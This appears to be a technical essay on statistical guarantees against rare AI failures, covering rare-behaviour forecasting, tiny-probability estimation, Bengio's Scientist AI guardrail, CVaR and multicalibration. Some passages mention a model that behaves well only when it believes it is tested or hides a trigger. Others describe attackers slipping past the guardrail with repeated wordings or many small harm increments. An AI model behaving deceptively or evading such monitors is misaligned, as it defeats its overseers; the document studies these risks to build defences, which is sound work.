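A designer who wants to claim that all k groups have error rates below some limit can keep the overall chance of a false claim at 5 percent by allowing each group's test only a 5/k percent chance. If a group's n test cases produce no errors, the limit is then log(20k)/n, which for 100 groups is 7.6/n instead of the 3/n for a single group. Reaching the same limit for all 100 groups therefore takes about 2.5 times as many cases in each, a surprisingly small increase.

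Another option is to pull each measured rate towards the overall average. If the 100 measured rates have a standard deviation of 3.5 points and chance alone would produce 3, the real differences between groups have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The estimate then keeps about a quarter of each group's distance from the average, so if the average is 10 percent, a measured rate of 18 percent becomes an estimate of 12. This works well when the groups differ mildly. It is risky for finding concentrated error, because a small group with a real error rate of 60 percent would be pulled towards the average along with the groups whose rates are high by chance.

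Choosing between models creates the opposite bias. If a designer trains 50 models and keeps the one with the best worst-group score, luck probably helped that model, and its score on those cases will be too good. The final score should come from cases not used to choose the model.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test that finds no failures doesn't distinguish queries that almost caused one from queries that came nowhere near it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference in a four-step method. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer sampled from the model shows the behaviour in question. For example, a query that gets a harmful answer once in a thousand tries has an elicitation probability of 0.001.

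1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, from the probabilities the model gives to particular words or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high on the other.
4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

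The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide family of distributions, the top scores fall along such a line once the sample is large enough.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p above 0.01 percent, and one in 1,000 has p above 0.1 percent. This tenfold step in rarity multiplies −log p by 0.75. If each further tenfold step does the same, the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 0.6 percent, the worst of 100,000 about 2 percent, and the worst of a million about 5 percent. Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would probably have shown no failure.

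Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their forecasts with those of a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, while their method fits a line to the ten highest scores.

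| Forecast | Typical error, top-ten method | Typical error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Fraction of queries above a set probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure overall (1,000 test queries) | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

A factor of 50 is a large error, though most of the probabilities were tiny and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The top-ten method underestimated the highest probability, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a telltale keyword. The typical error was a factor of 1.5.

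The method assumes that the queries in use come from the same source as the test queries and that nobody adapts them to the model. It also fits its line to only ten points, so a different test set can give a noticeably different line. The largest deployments in the experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test, while real ones can be millions of times larger.

Selective deviation poses a more basic difficulty for the forecast, which relies on bad queries shading gradually into worse ones. If a model were accurate on every query except a chosen few, the top ten in an ordinary test would come from the accurate queries and carry no information about the chosen few.

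### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods against known probabilities. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words. For each model and kind of input, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find how likely the model was to give a particular token (a word or piece of a word) the highest score. They kept tokens with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

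Two of the methods draw inputs from a distribution tilted towards those that produce the token, then correct for the tilt with importance weights. One tilts each position in the input separately, and the other takes a random walk through whole inputs.

The other two methods extrapolate without finding any example. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The more complex one, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), runs the model on 65,000 random inputs, records the activations just before the output, and splits each set of activations into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part and counts how many of the 4.3 billion artificial combinations would produce the token. The estimate is right only if the two parts are independent, and the split guarantees only that they are uncorrelated.

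Wu and Hilton scored the estimates by a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table gives the average loss over the eight kinds of input.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
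| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The search methods performed best, but a loss of 1.5 is still poor. A method that always estimated eleven times too high, or about four times too low, would have the same loss.

These scores also overstate how well the methods work. Several often estimated exactly zero, for which the loss is infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has the true probabilities in practice. They repeated the test on the raw estimates with a loss that stays finite at zero. The search methods' estimates often collapsed to zero on the rarest tokens, and QLD's estimates were too high, especially for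 the rarest.

Parulekar and Liu also tried their own method, which reaches a rare event in stages, much as a one-in-a-million event can be the product of six one-in-ten steps. The method starts with many random activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, and copies them. It then moves the copies at random without letting them fall back below the level already reached, and repeats the process. Its estimates were less biased than QLD's but more scattered. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it did better than QLD on two of the three models and equally well on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD did better because it tended to overestimate. For an audit of catastrophic failures, a method that reliably overestimates may be the better choice. The staged method can also underestimate badly where its fitted distribution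 of activations has the wrong tails, as it did on strings of hexadecimal characters.

An estimate of zero from a search means only that the search found nothing. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A hidden trigger in a model might be just as hard to find, so Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that use the activations, even though the search methods scored better.

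They suggest using such methods on a model that behaves well only when it believes it is under test. The designer would choose a broad distribution that gives every input the model could meet in use some probability, however small, and then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output. So far the evidence covers only single tokens, inputs made of independently drawn tokens, and models with at most four layers. Under such a broad distribution, the probability of one specific trigger could also be far smaller than one in a billion, the lowest probability checked against the true value in these experiments.

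## Giving high-stakes queries more weight in an AI world model

Ordinary tests rarely find one-in-a-million failures, so it would help if training penalized such failures heavily. The Scientist AI proposal by Bengio and colleagues would do this by requiring training to give a minimum share of its weight to safety-relevant queries, the ones whose answers decide whether a harmful output gets through. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, received C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments in September 2026, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Because the system is still under development, the rule has no experimental record yet and is supported only by arithmetic and argument.

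### What the Predictor learns to answer

The Predictor returns the probability that a given statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it returns 0.05 for rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. An ordinary language model instead learns what people are likely to write, even if it is false.

Software labels every training record before the Predictor sees it. Direct measurements, proofs and program outputs count as facts. Everything else is labeled as a statement that a certain source made at a certain time. For example, the Predictor learns that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The truth of that claim is a separate, latent variable, which nobody observes directly but which helps to explain the records.

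Suppose a compound has a 10 percent chance of being toxic before any evidence. Laboratories report toxicity 90 percent of the time when a compound is toxic and 5 percent of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, one such report raises the probability to 67 percent, and two independent reports raise it to 97 percent. These are posterior probabilities, which follow from the data and a starting belief called the prior. The Predictor's target is the posterior for every query it might receive, under a broad prior that favours theories with short descriptions. Its loss is zero only if all its answers match the posterior, so the loss is already an excess loss.

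No computer could work through every possible theory, so a second trained model, the Explainer, generates a few latent statements that might be relevant to a query, such as "this compound is toxic". The Predictor assigns them probabilities, and training adjusts those probabilities together with the answer.

### The two harm queries behind each answer

Before the surrounding software releases an answer, it asks the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm H if it releases the answer, and again if it releases nothing. The guardrail then computes

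(log-odds of H if released) − (log-odds of H if withheld),

where the log-odds of a probability p is log[p/(1 − p)], and a negative result counts as zero. If the result reaches a threshold α, the software withholds the answer.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would and a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the software returns no prediction. LawZero doesn't give the chance of harm without the release. If it were 1 percent, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by 3.7. If the Predictor had estimated a 1.1 percent chance of harm from the release instead of 30 percent, the rise would have been only 0.1, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would have allowed the answer.

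The guardrail compares two estimates, so an error in either one can hide a harm. Suppose the posterior probability of harm is 10 percent with the release and 1 percent without it. A Predictor that gives 1 percent for both hides the difference and incurs an extra log loss of 0.144 nats on the query with the release. A Predictor that gives 10 percent for both also hides it, but its extra log loss is only 0.071 nats, on the query without the release. Training therefore has to penalize overstated background risk as well as understated risk from the release.

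### A minimum share of the weight

Requirement 5.17 in Bengio and colleagues' paper defines the training loss as a weighted average over queries,

sum of π(query) × loss(query),

where the weights π add up to 1. Safety-relevant queries must together have a weight of at least τ, a number above zero that the designer chooses. Bengio and colleagues don't suggest a value. The weights need not match how often users ask each kind of query, and anyone can write new queries, so training doesn't have to repeat a few rare examples until the network memorizes them.

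Suppose the posterior probability of harm is 0.1 for a query and the Predictor answers 0.001. Its excess loss is

0.1 × log(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.999) = 0.461 − 0.094 = 0.367 nats.

Suppose also that one query in a million is of this kind, and that the developers accept any Predictor with an average excess loss of at most 0.001 nats. The table shows how much understating the harm adds to this average if the Predictor is perfect on all other queries.

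| Weight on safety-relevant queries | Where the Predictor understates the harm | Added to the average | Within 0.001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | All of them | 0.00000037 nats | Yes |
| 10 percent | All of them | 0.037 nats | No |
| 10 percent | 2.7 percent of them | 0.001 nats | Just |
| 10 percent, split equally among 100 classes | One whole class | 0.00037 nats | Yes |

Raising the weight of high-stakes queries from one millionth to 10 percent makes a general policy of understating harm impossible to hide, and the other queries lose only a tenth of their weight. But a Predictor could still pass easily while understating the harm for every query about, say, one family of toxins, or even for two whole classes of queries.

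The excess loss on a class can be at most the weighted average excess loss divided by the class's weight, just as the earlier limit divided the average by the class's frequency. Each class has a weight of 0.001, so an average of 0.001 nats allows an excess loss of up to 1 nat on any one class. To hold every class to 0.001 nats through the weighted average alone, the developers would have to lower their tolerance for that average to a millionth of a nat.

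A separate limit on each class is much more effective. The Predictor that understates harm throughout one class has an excess loss of 0.367 nats on that class, which is 367 times a limit of 0.001. Training could aim for this limit by minimizing the largest class loss, as Group DRO does. If training can compute the loss against the posterior, it wouldn't need the baselines that Oren and colleagues and Xie and colleagues had to add.

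Even with this limit, the Predictor could understate the harm on 0.27 percent of the queries in each class. By the rule of three, finding no such error in about 1,100 queries from a class would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher. Making the same claim for all 100 classes at once would take about 2,800 queries from each, again with no such errors.

### Which queries fill the share

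The guardrail runs two harm queries for every answer, and nearly all of them concern harmless answers, such as the average temperature in Zagreb. Under Requirement 5.17, all queries of this form count as safety-relevant. A designer could therefore comply fully by giving the whole group 10 percent of the total weight and keeping the queries within it in their natural proportions. If one in a million of these queries involved a real hazard, understating the harm in every such case would add only 0.000000037 nats to the average loss.

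The choice of queries therefore matters at least as much as τ. Designers can define classes of queries by subject, such as toxins, malicious software or attempts to disable monitoring. They can't select hazardous queries by posterior probability of harm, because the Predictor is supposed to estimate that probability. Each class needs harmless cases, or the Predictor could do well by giving the whole class the same high probability.

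### Severe harms with small probabilities

The log loss penalizes understating a harm less when the harm's posterior probability is small. Answering 0.001 percent when the posterior is 0.1 percent raises the expected loss by 0.0036 nats, about a hundredth of the increase from answering 0.1 percent when the posterior is 10 percent. Both answers are too low by a factor of 100 and shift the log-odds by about 4.6 or 4.7, so they mislead the guardrail about equally. If all the safety-relevant queries were about harms with a posterior of 0.1 percent and together had 10 percent of the weight, a Predictor could understate every one of them by a factor of 100 and add only 0.00036 nats to its expected loss.

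The next table shows how far off the Predictor can be under a limit of 0.001 nats on a class, assuming its error is the same for every query in the class.

| Posterior probability of harm | Lowest answer within the limit | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7% | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.62% | 0.48 |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 1.8 |
| 0.01% | About 1 in 600 million | 11 |

A limit that works well for moderately likely harms barely protects against a catastrophe with a probability of one in 10,000. The designer could set stricter limits for classes of unlikely harms, with each limit roughly proportional to the harms' probability. A loss based on the squared difference in log-odds would penalize a hundredfold understatement of a probability almost equally at any level. But it needs the posterior itself as a target, whereas the log loss also works when training data record only whether the event happened.

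### What the safety theorem relies on

Theorem 5.26 is the bound on dangerous Predictors mentioned in the first section. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen amount, compared with never answering. The posterior determines that rise, so a Predictor can't avoid being classified as dangerous by underestimating its own danger.

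The proof is short.

1. Sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss.
2. For each band, take the fraction of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized networks. Let R be the largest of these fractions.
3. Assume that training multiplies the dangerous fraction within a band by at most a factor C. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is then at most C × R.
4. Average over the bands. Since no band exceeds C × R, the overall chance of a dangerous Predictor doesn't either.

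This proof doesn't use the minimum weight τ. It uses the loss only to sort Predictors into bands, so the same steps would work if safety-relevant queries had almost no weight. In an informal passage, Bengio and colleagues say the theorem requires dangerous Predictors to have at least a certain loss, but the formal statement doesn't include this condition.

The theorem gives a useful bound only if R and C are small. To show why R should be small, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot, where the harm occurs only if the Predictor misjudges 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1 percent of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 errors is 10^(−20,000).

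They describe this figure as illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the figure depends almost entirely on independence. If a Predictor had learned to treat sympathetic wording as safe, that one rule could cause all 10,000 errors. The dangerous fraction would then be about as large as the fraction of Predictors that learned the rule, which could be 1 percent or more.

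An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. In its simplest case, a Predictor's error is equally likely to point in any direction in a high-dimensional space. Suppose the space has a million dimensions and 10,000 of them matter to the harm. On average, 1 percent of the squared error falls in those 10,000, and the chance that at least 2 percent does is below one in 10^600. But real networks don't make errors equally in all directions, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such concentration can stop being rare if the harmful errors coincide with directions in which many low-loss Predictors differ. They also acknowledge that localized errors remain possible within a band. They argue that only a few of the possible locations and signs would serve one harmful plan, but they haven't established this for any specific scenario.

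The minimum weight could support a different and more direct argument. Suppose a harm can happen only if the Predictor understates the risk on a fraction s of the safety-relevant weight, at a cost of at least c nats per query. Its average loss is then at least

τ × s × c,

and every band below that level contains no Predictor that could cause the harm. With τ = 0.1 and c = 0.367, this minimum is 0.037 nats if the harm requires errors on all the safety-relevant queries, and 0.00037 if it requires errors on one class in 100. If it requires errors on 10,000 queries out of 100 million equally weighted ones, the minimum falls to 0.0000037. This argument needs no assumption about which Predictors training tends to produce, but it is weak for harms that depend on only a few queries.

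The argument from rarity is also weak for those harms. With the same 1 percent chance per error, ten independent errors would occur together in one Predictor out of 10^20, but a single error would occur in one out of 100, and the toxin example needs only one wrong judgment. The theorem excludes such harms, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Avoiding these harms depends on the Predictor's accuracy on each class.

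Some risk would remain even with a perfect Predictor. Suppose the guardrail's threshold is 0.1, and an attacker obtains 100 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.09. If these increases add up, they total 9 and multiply the odds by about 8,000. Bengio and colleagues treat the safety of the whole sequence of answers as a separate condition that developers must check or assume. Giving more weight to safety-relevant queries in training would not reduce this risk, because the Predictor's answers would already be right.

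### Harms with no observed answer

A harm query is a question about what would happen if the software released a particular answer. Developers may see what happened, but only for answers that the Predictor judged safe, because the guardrail withholds the rest. The proposal also forbids using these outcomes as a training signal in the same run, since this could reward the Predictor for influencing events. Developers may add them to the data for a later run, so corrections have to wait until then.

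Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* connects this problem to work by Paul Christiano and collaborators on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report the information it holds about things nobody observes. A model usually needs training examples of a variable before it can answer queries about it, and hidden causes have none. Bengio proposes expressing hidden causes in ordinary language and using the posterior as the training target. The posterior follows from the prior and the data, so a correct answer exists even for events that nobody will see.

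Exact Bayesian inference over theories of the whole world is infeasible, so training has to use an approximate target, and extra weight on a query then pushes the Predictor to agree with the approximation. Suppose the true posterior is 0.1 and the approximate target is 0.001. A Predictor that answers 0.001 has no measured excess loss, whatever the weight on the query, while one that correctly answers 0.1 has a measured excess loss of about 0.1 nats, and more weight pushes it harder towards the wrong answer.

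The Predictor helps compute the target, so the target could share its errors. If the Predictor gives too low a probability to "this step makes the toxin stable", every estimate that depends on this step will be too low, and the estimates will agree with one another. DoReMi had a similar weakness, since its reference model could share the proxy's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues argue that a false judgment of safety would need a chain of stated reasons, and that training penalizes errors along the chain. This helps if some of the reasons make predictions that the data can contradict, but much less if the mistake concerns a mechanism for which there is no relevant data.

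Developers could measure part of this problem by removing all mention of the outcomes of known accidents from the training data, asking the Predictor for the probability of each outcome, and scoring its answers against the record. They could also report the loss separately for queries with observed answers and for queries with only approximate targets. A low loss on the second kind shows only that the Predictor's answers match the approximation.

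*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) covers harms that never appear in the data. It uses a "cautious" theory, one that is plausible given the data and gives harm a high probability, instead of averaging over theories. With enough data, the probability of harm under this theory is an upper bound on the true probability, assuming the prior gives the true theory a nonzero probability.

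Suppose three theories remain. One way to choose the cautious one is to multiply each theory's posterior probability by the chance of harm it predicts, then pick the theory with the largest product.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.0007 |
| B | 25% | 10% | 0.025 |
| C | 5% | 90% | 0.045 |

The average over the theories gives a 7 percent chance of harm, while the cautious choice, theory C, gives 90 percent. If further data lowered C's posterior probability to 2 percent, the product of that probability and C's predicted chance of harm would fall to 0.018. The cautious choice would then be theory B, which gives a 10 percent chance of harm. This method counteracts targets that are too low, but only if the dangerous theory is among those considered. A world model would have to sample a few theories from an enormous number, and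 it could easily miss an unlikely one like C.

### Charging more for missed harms

Missing a real harm usually does more damage than a false alarm, so a designer might want training to penalize it more. Multiplying the loss by ten whenever the harm occurs, for example, also multiplies the Predictor's odds by ten at the optimum, as with the outcome weights discussed earlier. The Predictor then gives 53 percent when the chance of harm is 10 percent. That conflicts with the proposal's requirement that the loss reach its minimum only at the posterior.

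The weight also doesn't make the guardrail more cautious, because it raises both of the guardrail's log-odds by log 10, or 2.3, and leaves the difference between them unchanged. If the true probabilities are 10 percent with the release and 1 percent without it, the weight distorts them to 53 and 9.2 percent, but the difference in log-odds is 2.4 both before and after. A guardrail that compared the harm probability with a fixed ceiling would become more cautious, but lowering the ceiling would have the same effect without distorting the Predictor's answers.

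A designer could instead multiply the excess loss by ten only when the answer is below the target. The loss would still be zero only at the posterior, so a Predictor with an exact target would learn the right probability. With an approximate target, its answers would be too high. For example, if the approximation gives 5 percent half the time and 15 percent the other half, the best answer under this loss is about 14 percent, although the average is 10. The overestimate grows with the noise in the target, and it also affects the estimate of harm without the release.

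Bengio and colleagues build the caution into the guardrail. Developers set a low threshold, add a margin for the Predictor's error, and withhold answers when the uncertainty is large. They can adjust and audit these settings without retraining, and the Predictor's probabilities stay usable for other purposes. The approach assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis. If a doctor asks about a drug interaction in an emergency, for example, withholding the answer could harm the patient as much as giving a wrong one.

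### Equal weight for interchangeable outcomes

Requirement 5.17 also restricts how designers distribute the weights. If two future outcomes are interchangeable under the prior, queries about one must have the same weight as the matching queries about the other. Otherwise the loss could differ between two Predictors merely because their errors concern different outcomes, which might introduce a preference between outcomes into training.

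Suppose a machine's dial stops at random on one of 20 positions, and position 7 causes an accident. The prior gives each position the same probability, so queries about position 7 must have the same weight as queries about any other position. They can therefore have at most 5 percent of the total weight, even if a designer wants to give them 10 percent. With 1,000 positions, the maximum would be 0.1 percent.

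The rule is less restrictive for most real hazards because it applies only to interchangeable outcomes, which must have the same prior probability and the same relation to everything in the past. "This compound is lethal" and "this compound is harmless" are rarely interchangeable, since the evidence bears on them differently. Designers can therefore give questions about toxins more weight than questions about the weather. The rule matters mainly where chance determines who suffers a harm, such as which of several similar towns a storm hits.

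Limits on each class can satisfy the condition if the list includes the matching classes. Swapping the outcomes then only swaps the classes' losses, so the largest loss stays the same. With 20 dial positions, the designer would need 20 classes instead of one and would have to test each.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is difficult to test from a model's behaviour and may need relaxing. The condition also doesn't rule out every kind of steering. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down at random, and the Predictor's answers can influence the direction. Treating up and down alike rules out a Predictor that always pushes the number towards 10, because the mirror image of that policy pushes towards −10, but it allows one that always pushes towards zero, because that policy is its own mirror image.

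### Guarantees that hold on average

The proposal also includes a guarantee against confident errors. An answer fails if it is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the posterior is more than ρ away from the same end. With ρ = 0.05, answering 0.001 when the posterior is 0.1 is a failure, because 0.001 is below 0.025 and 0.1 is above 0.05. Bengio and colleagues show that the proportion of failures among the queries asked in use goes to zero as training continues. This follows almost directly from their assumption that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all such queries.

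The guarantee concerns the proportion of queries that fail, so it provides little assurance about rare queries after limited training. If one query in 100,000 fails and one in a million involves a real hazard, the Predictor could fail on every hazard. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in Remark 4.15 that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare queries, and they compare this to a well-established scientific theory that breaks down when experiments reach untested conditions.

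If the posterior probability of a catastrophe is 0.001, an answer of zero doesn't count as a failure at ρ = 0.05. The designer would have to set ρ below 0.001 to cover such cases.

This guarantee covers the queries asked in use, so weighting the training queries doesn't change it. A designer could instead ask for a similar guarantee on the weighted mixture. If the failure rate on that mixture is one in 10,000 and safety-relevant queries have 10 percent of the weight, at most one in 1,000 of them fails. A separate limit on each class's failure rate would be stronger, for the same reason as a separate limit on its loss.

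Margins in the guardrail have the same weakness. Suppose the Predictor's answers are within 0.01 of the posterior on 99.999 percent of queries, and the guardrail allows for an error of that size. The margin does not cover larger errors on the remaining 0.001 percent, where the Predictor might answer 0.001 when the posterior is 0.1. Those queries may also become common, because users choose what to ask, and once someone finds a wording that gets past the guardrail, others can repeat it.

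## Errors that fall outside the protected groups

A separate limit on each class of queries protects only the classes the designers have listed. Suppose they sort safety-relevant queries into 100 classes by subject, and the Predictor understates the harm whenever a request mentions a school project. If one query in 1,000 in every class mentions one, every class still passes the limit of 0.001 nats, because that limit allows errors as large as those in the toxin example on up to 0.27 percent of a class's queries. All the classes have the same loss, so Group DRO does not give any of them more weight.

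### How CVaR dilutes a small error

CVaR needs no list, because it averages the loss over the worst-off fraction α of cases, whatever they have in common. It works well if the pattern covers at least that fraction. If the pattern covers a smaller fraction f, the wrong answers fill only f/α of the tail, and better-served cases fill the rest. Suppose the error costs L nats on each affected case and the model has no loss anywhere else. Then

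CVaR = (f/α) × L.

The table uses a loss of 5 nats, which a model incurs by giving a probability of 0.7 percent to something that happens.

| Share of cases with the error | Average loss | CVaR, worst 10% | CVaR, worst 1% | CVaR, worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000005 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |

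Conditional value at risk (CVaR) over the worst 1 percent of cases weights all three errors 100 times as heavily as the average loss does. That is enough to limit the error on one case in 1,000, but a CVaR of 0.001 nats would still allow a loss of 10 nats on a pattern that occurs in one case in a million.

In practice, the other cases in the tail also have losses. If every query has a 5 percent chance of harm and the model predicts this correctly, the 5 percent of cases where harm occurs each have a loss of 3 nats. These cases alone fill the worst 1 percent. Wrong answers with a loss of 5 nats then displace cases with a loss of 3, so they add only 2 × f/α to the objective. Shrinking α to match f doesn't solve the problem. With a million training examples and α at one in a million, the objective is the loss on the single worst example, which may well have a wrong label.

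### Calibration on every group a test can pick out

A designer who can't list the groups to protect may still be able to list the tests that could define one. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) used this idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to define a guarantee they call multicalibration. Ordinary calibration is a weak requirement, since a model that gives every patient the average risk meets it. Multicalibration requires each predicted probability to match the average outcome among the people who receive it, within every group that a chosen class of computations can identify.

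The class might contain every combination of four yes-or-no attributes. If the triage notes record 200 such attributes, there are about a billion combinations, many of them overlapping. One might be patients over 70 with diabetes and nausea but no chest pain, a group nobody would have to name beforehand.

An auditing loop enforces the guarantee.

1. Take any model that gives probabilities.
2. For each group in the class, and each probability the model gives within it, compare that probability with how often the event happened.
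3. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, move the model's answers for those cases to the observed rate.
4. Repeat until no group fails.

Each correction lowers the average squared error by the share of cases it affects times the square of the gap. If every correction affects at least 0.1 percent of cases and closes a gap of at least 10 percentage points, each lowers the error by at least 0.00001, so the loop ends within 100,000 corrections. For the same reason, the guarantee reduces accuracy very little.

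Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found errors that a sensible list of groups had missed. They studied a predictor that estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be correct, after a loop had corrected the predictor for every topic. For computer-security answers that it rated 70 to 80 percent likely to be right, its average confidence was 76.1 percent, and 74.7 percent of the answers were right.

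But the topic contained two groups of answers. When the model's written reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, only 50.0 percent of its answers were right, at an average confidence of 75.6 percent. Of the rest, 90.6 percent were right, at an average confidence of 76.4 percent. By these figures, about two in five answers were in the overconfident group, and its overconfidence cancelled the other group's underconfidence within the topic. Correcting the confidence in both groups would cut the squared error on these answers from about 0.19 to 0.15.

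Fedorova and colleagues found additional groups by asking another language model simple questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Adding these groups to the topics lowered the squared error on new answers by 4.5 to 15 percent across four sets of questions. They also proved that extra groups help only if they provide information about the errors that the existing groups don't.

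### What the guarantee costs

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so protecting a billion groups takes about three times as many examples as protecting a thousand. It grows much faster as the groups get smaller. In the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, it grows as (1/s)^1.5, where s is the smallest group's share of the population. Protecting groups of one in 10,000 instead of one in 100 therefore requires 1,000 times as many examples.

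The auditor also has to reuse its data. Each correction changes which cases share a predicted probability, so later checks depend on earlier results, and the loop can start fitting chance patterns in the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this with techniques from differential privacy, which add noise to each measurement so that the model can't depend too closely on any one example.

Computation may be the harder limit, since checking a billion groups one by one takes a billion checks per round. A learning algorithm can sometimes search the class faster, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that finding a miscalibrated group is in general as hard as weak agnostic learning. That is the problem of finding any rule in a class that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance, and researchers believe that no efficient method for it exists for many classes.

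The amount of data multicalibration needs remained uncertain until *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settled it up to logarithmic factors. For a total calibration error of ε, multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ examples when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, compared with about 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. At ε = 0.01, that is a million examples against 10,000, ignoring constants. The original multicalibration algorithm needed about 1/ε⁷, or 100 trillion.

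This result weights each group's error by the group's share of the cases, so a group that makes up less than a fraction ε of them meets the guarantee whatever the model predicts for it. Limiting error on a group that makes up one in 10,000 cases requires ε below 0.0001, and the formula then gives a sample size of a trillion examples. That is a worst-case figure, and most real problems should need far fewer, but the group's share limits this guarantee just as it limits ERM and CVaR.

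### Doing well on every group at once

Multi-group learning gives a similar guarantee for loss instead of calibration. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, ask for one predictor whose loss on every group is within ε of the lowest loss that any model in a comparison class reaches on that group. The guarantee covers all groups above a minimum size, even if they overlap.

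In the earlier example with two groups and one probability, Group DRO gave everyone 50 percent, with a loss of 0.69 nats on both groups. Among models that give everyone the same probability, the best one for either group alone has a loss of 0.325 on that group. If these models are the comparison class, multi-group learning requires a loss of about 0.325 on both groups. No model in the class can do this, so the learner has to build a predictor outside the class that recognizes which group a case belongs to. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) notes that this is true in general, since each group may have a different best classifier.

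Minimizing error in each of two overlapping groups could require conflicting answers for the cases they share. Rothblum and Yona show that this happens for some measures of error, including one that combines accuracy with a requirement to treat similar people alike. It doesn't happen when the loss is an average over individual cases, as with squared loss and log loss, because the best answer for a case is then the same whichever group it is counted in.

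A guarantee for protected groups is weak if those groups don't describe the population well. Someone who wanted to treat a group badly could delete the features that identify it, and the remaining tests would pass.

### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

Rothblum and Yona's algorithm relies on outcome indistinguishability, which Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Outcome Indistinguishability*. Each case gets a simulated outcome drawn from the model's predicted probability, so a 10 percent prediction produces the event one time in ten. A test then receives a case with either its real outcome or its simulated one. The model passes if every test in a given class accepts cases with real outcomes and cases with simulated outcomes at rates within ε of each other.

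Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access for the tests.

- The test receives only cases and outcomes.
- It also receives the model's prediction for each sampled case. Passing at this level is essentially the same as being multicalibrated for a related class of groups.
- It can query the model on any case it likes.
- It can read the model's code.

Dwork and colleagues argue from these results that courts and other bodies that audit risk scores should be able to query the program, because records of past predictions are not enough. The stricter tests are also harder to pass. At the second level, a passing model need only be larger than the tests by a factor of about 1/ε². For tests that can query the model, the proven upper bound on the required size grows exponentially in 1/ε², and they prove under plausible assumptions that much of this growth is unavoidable.

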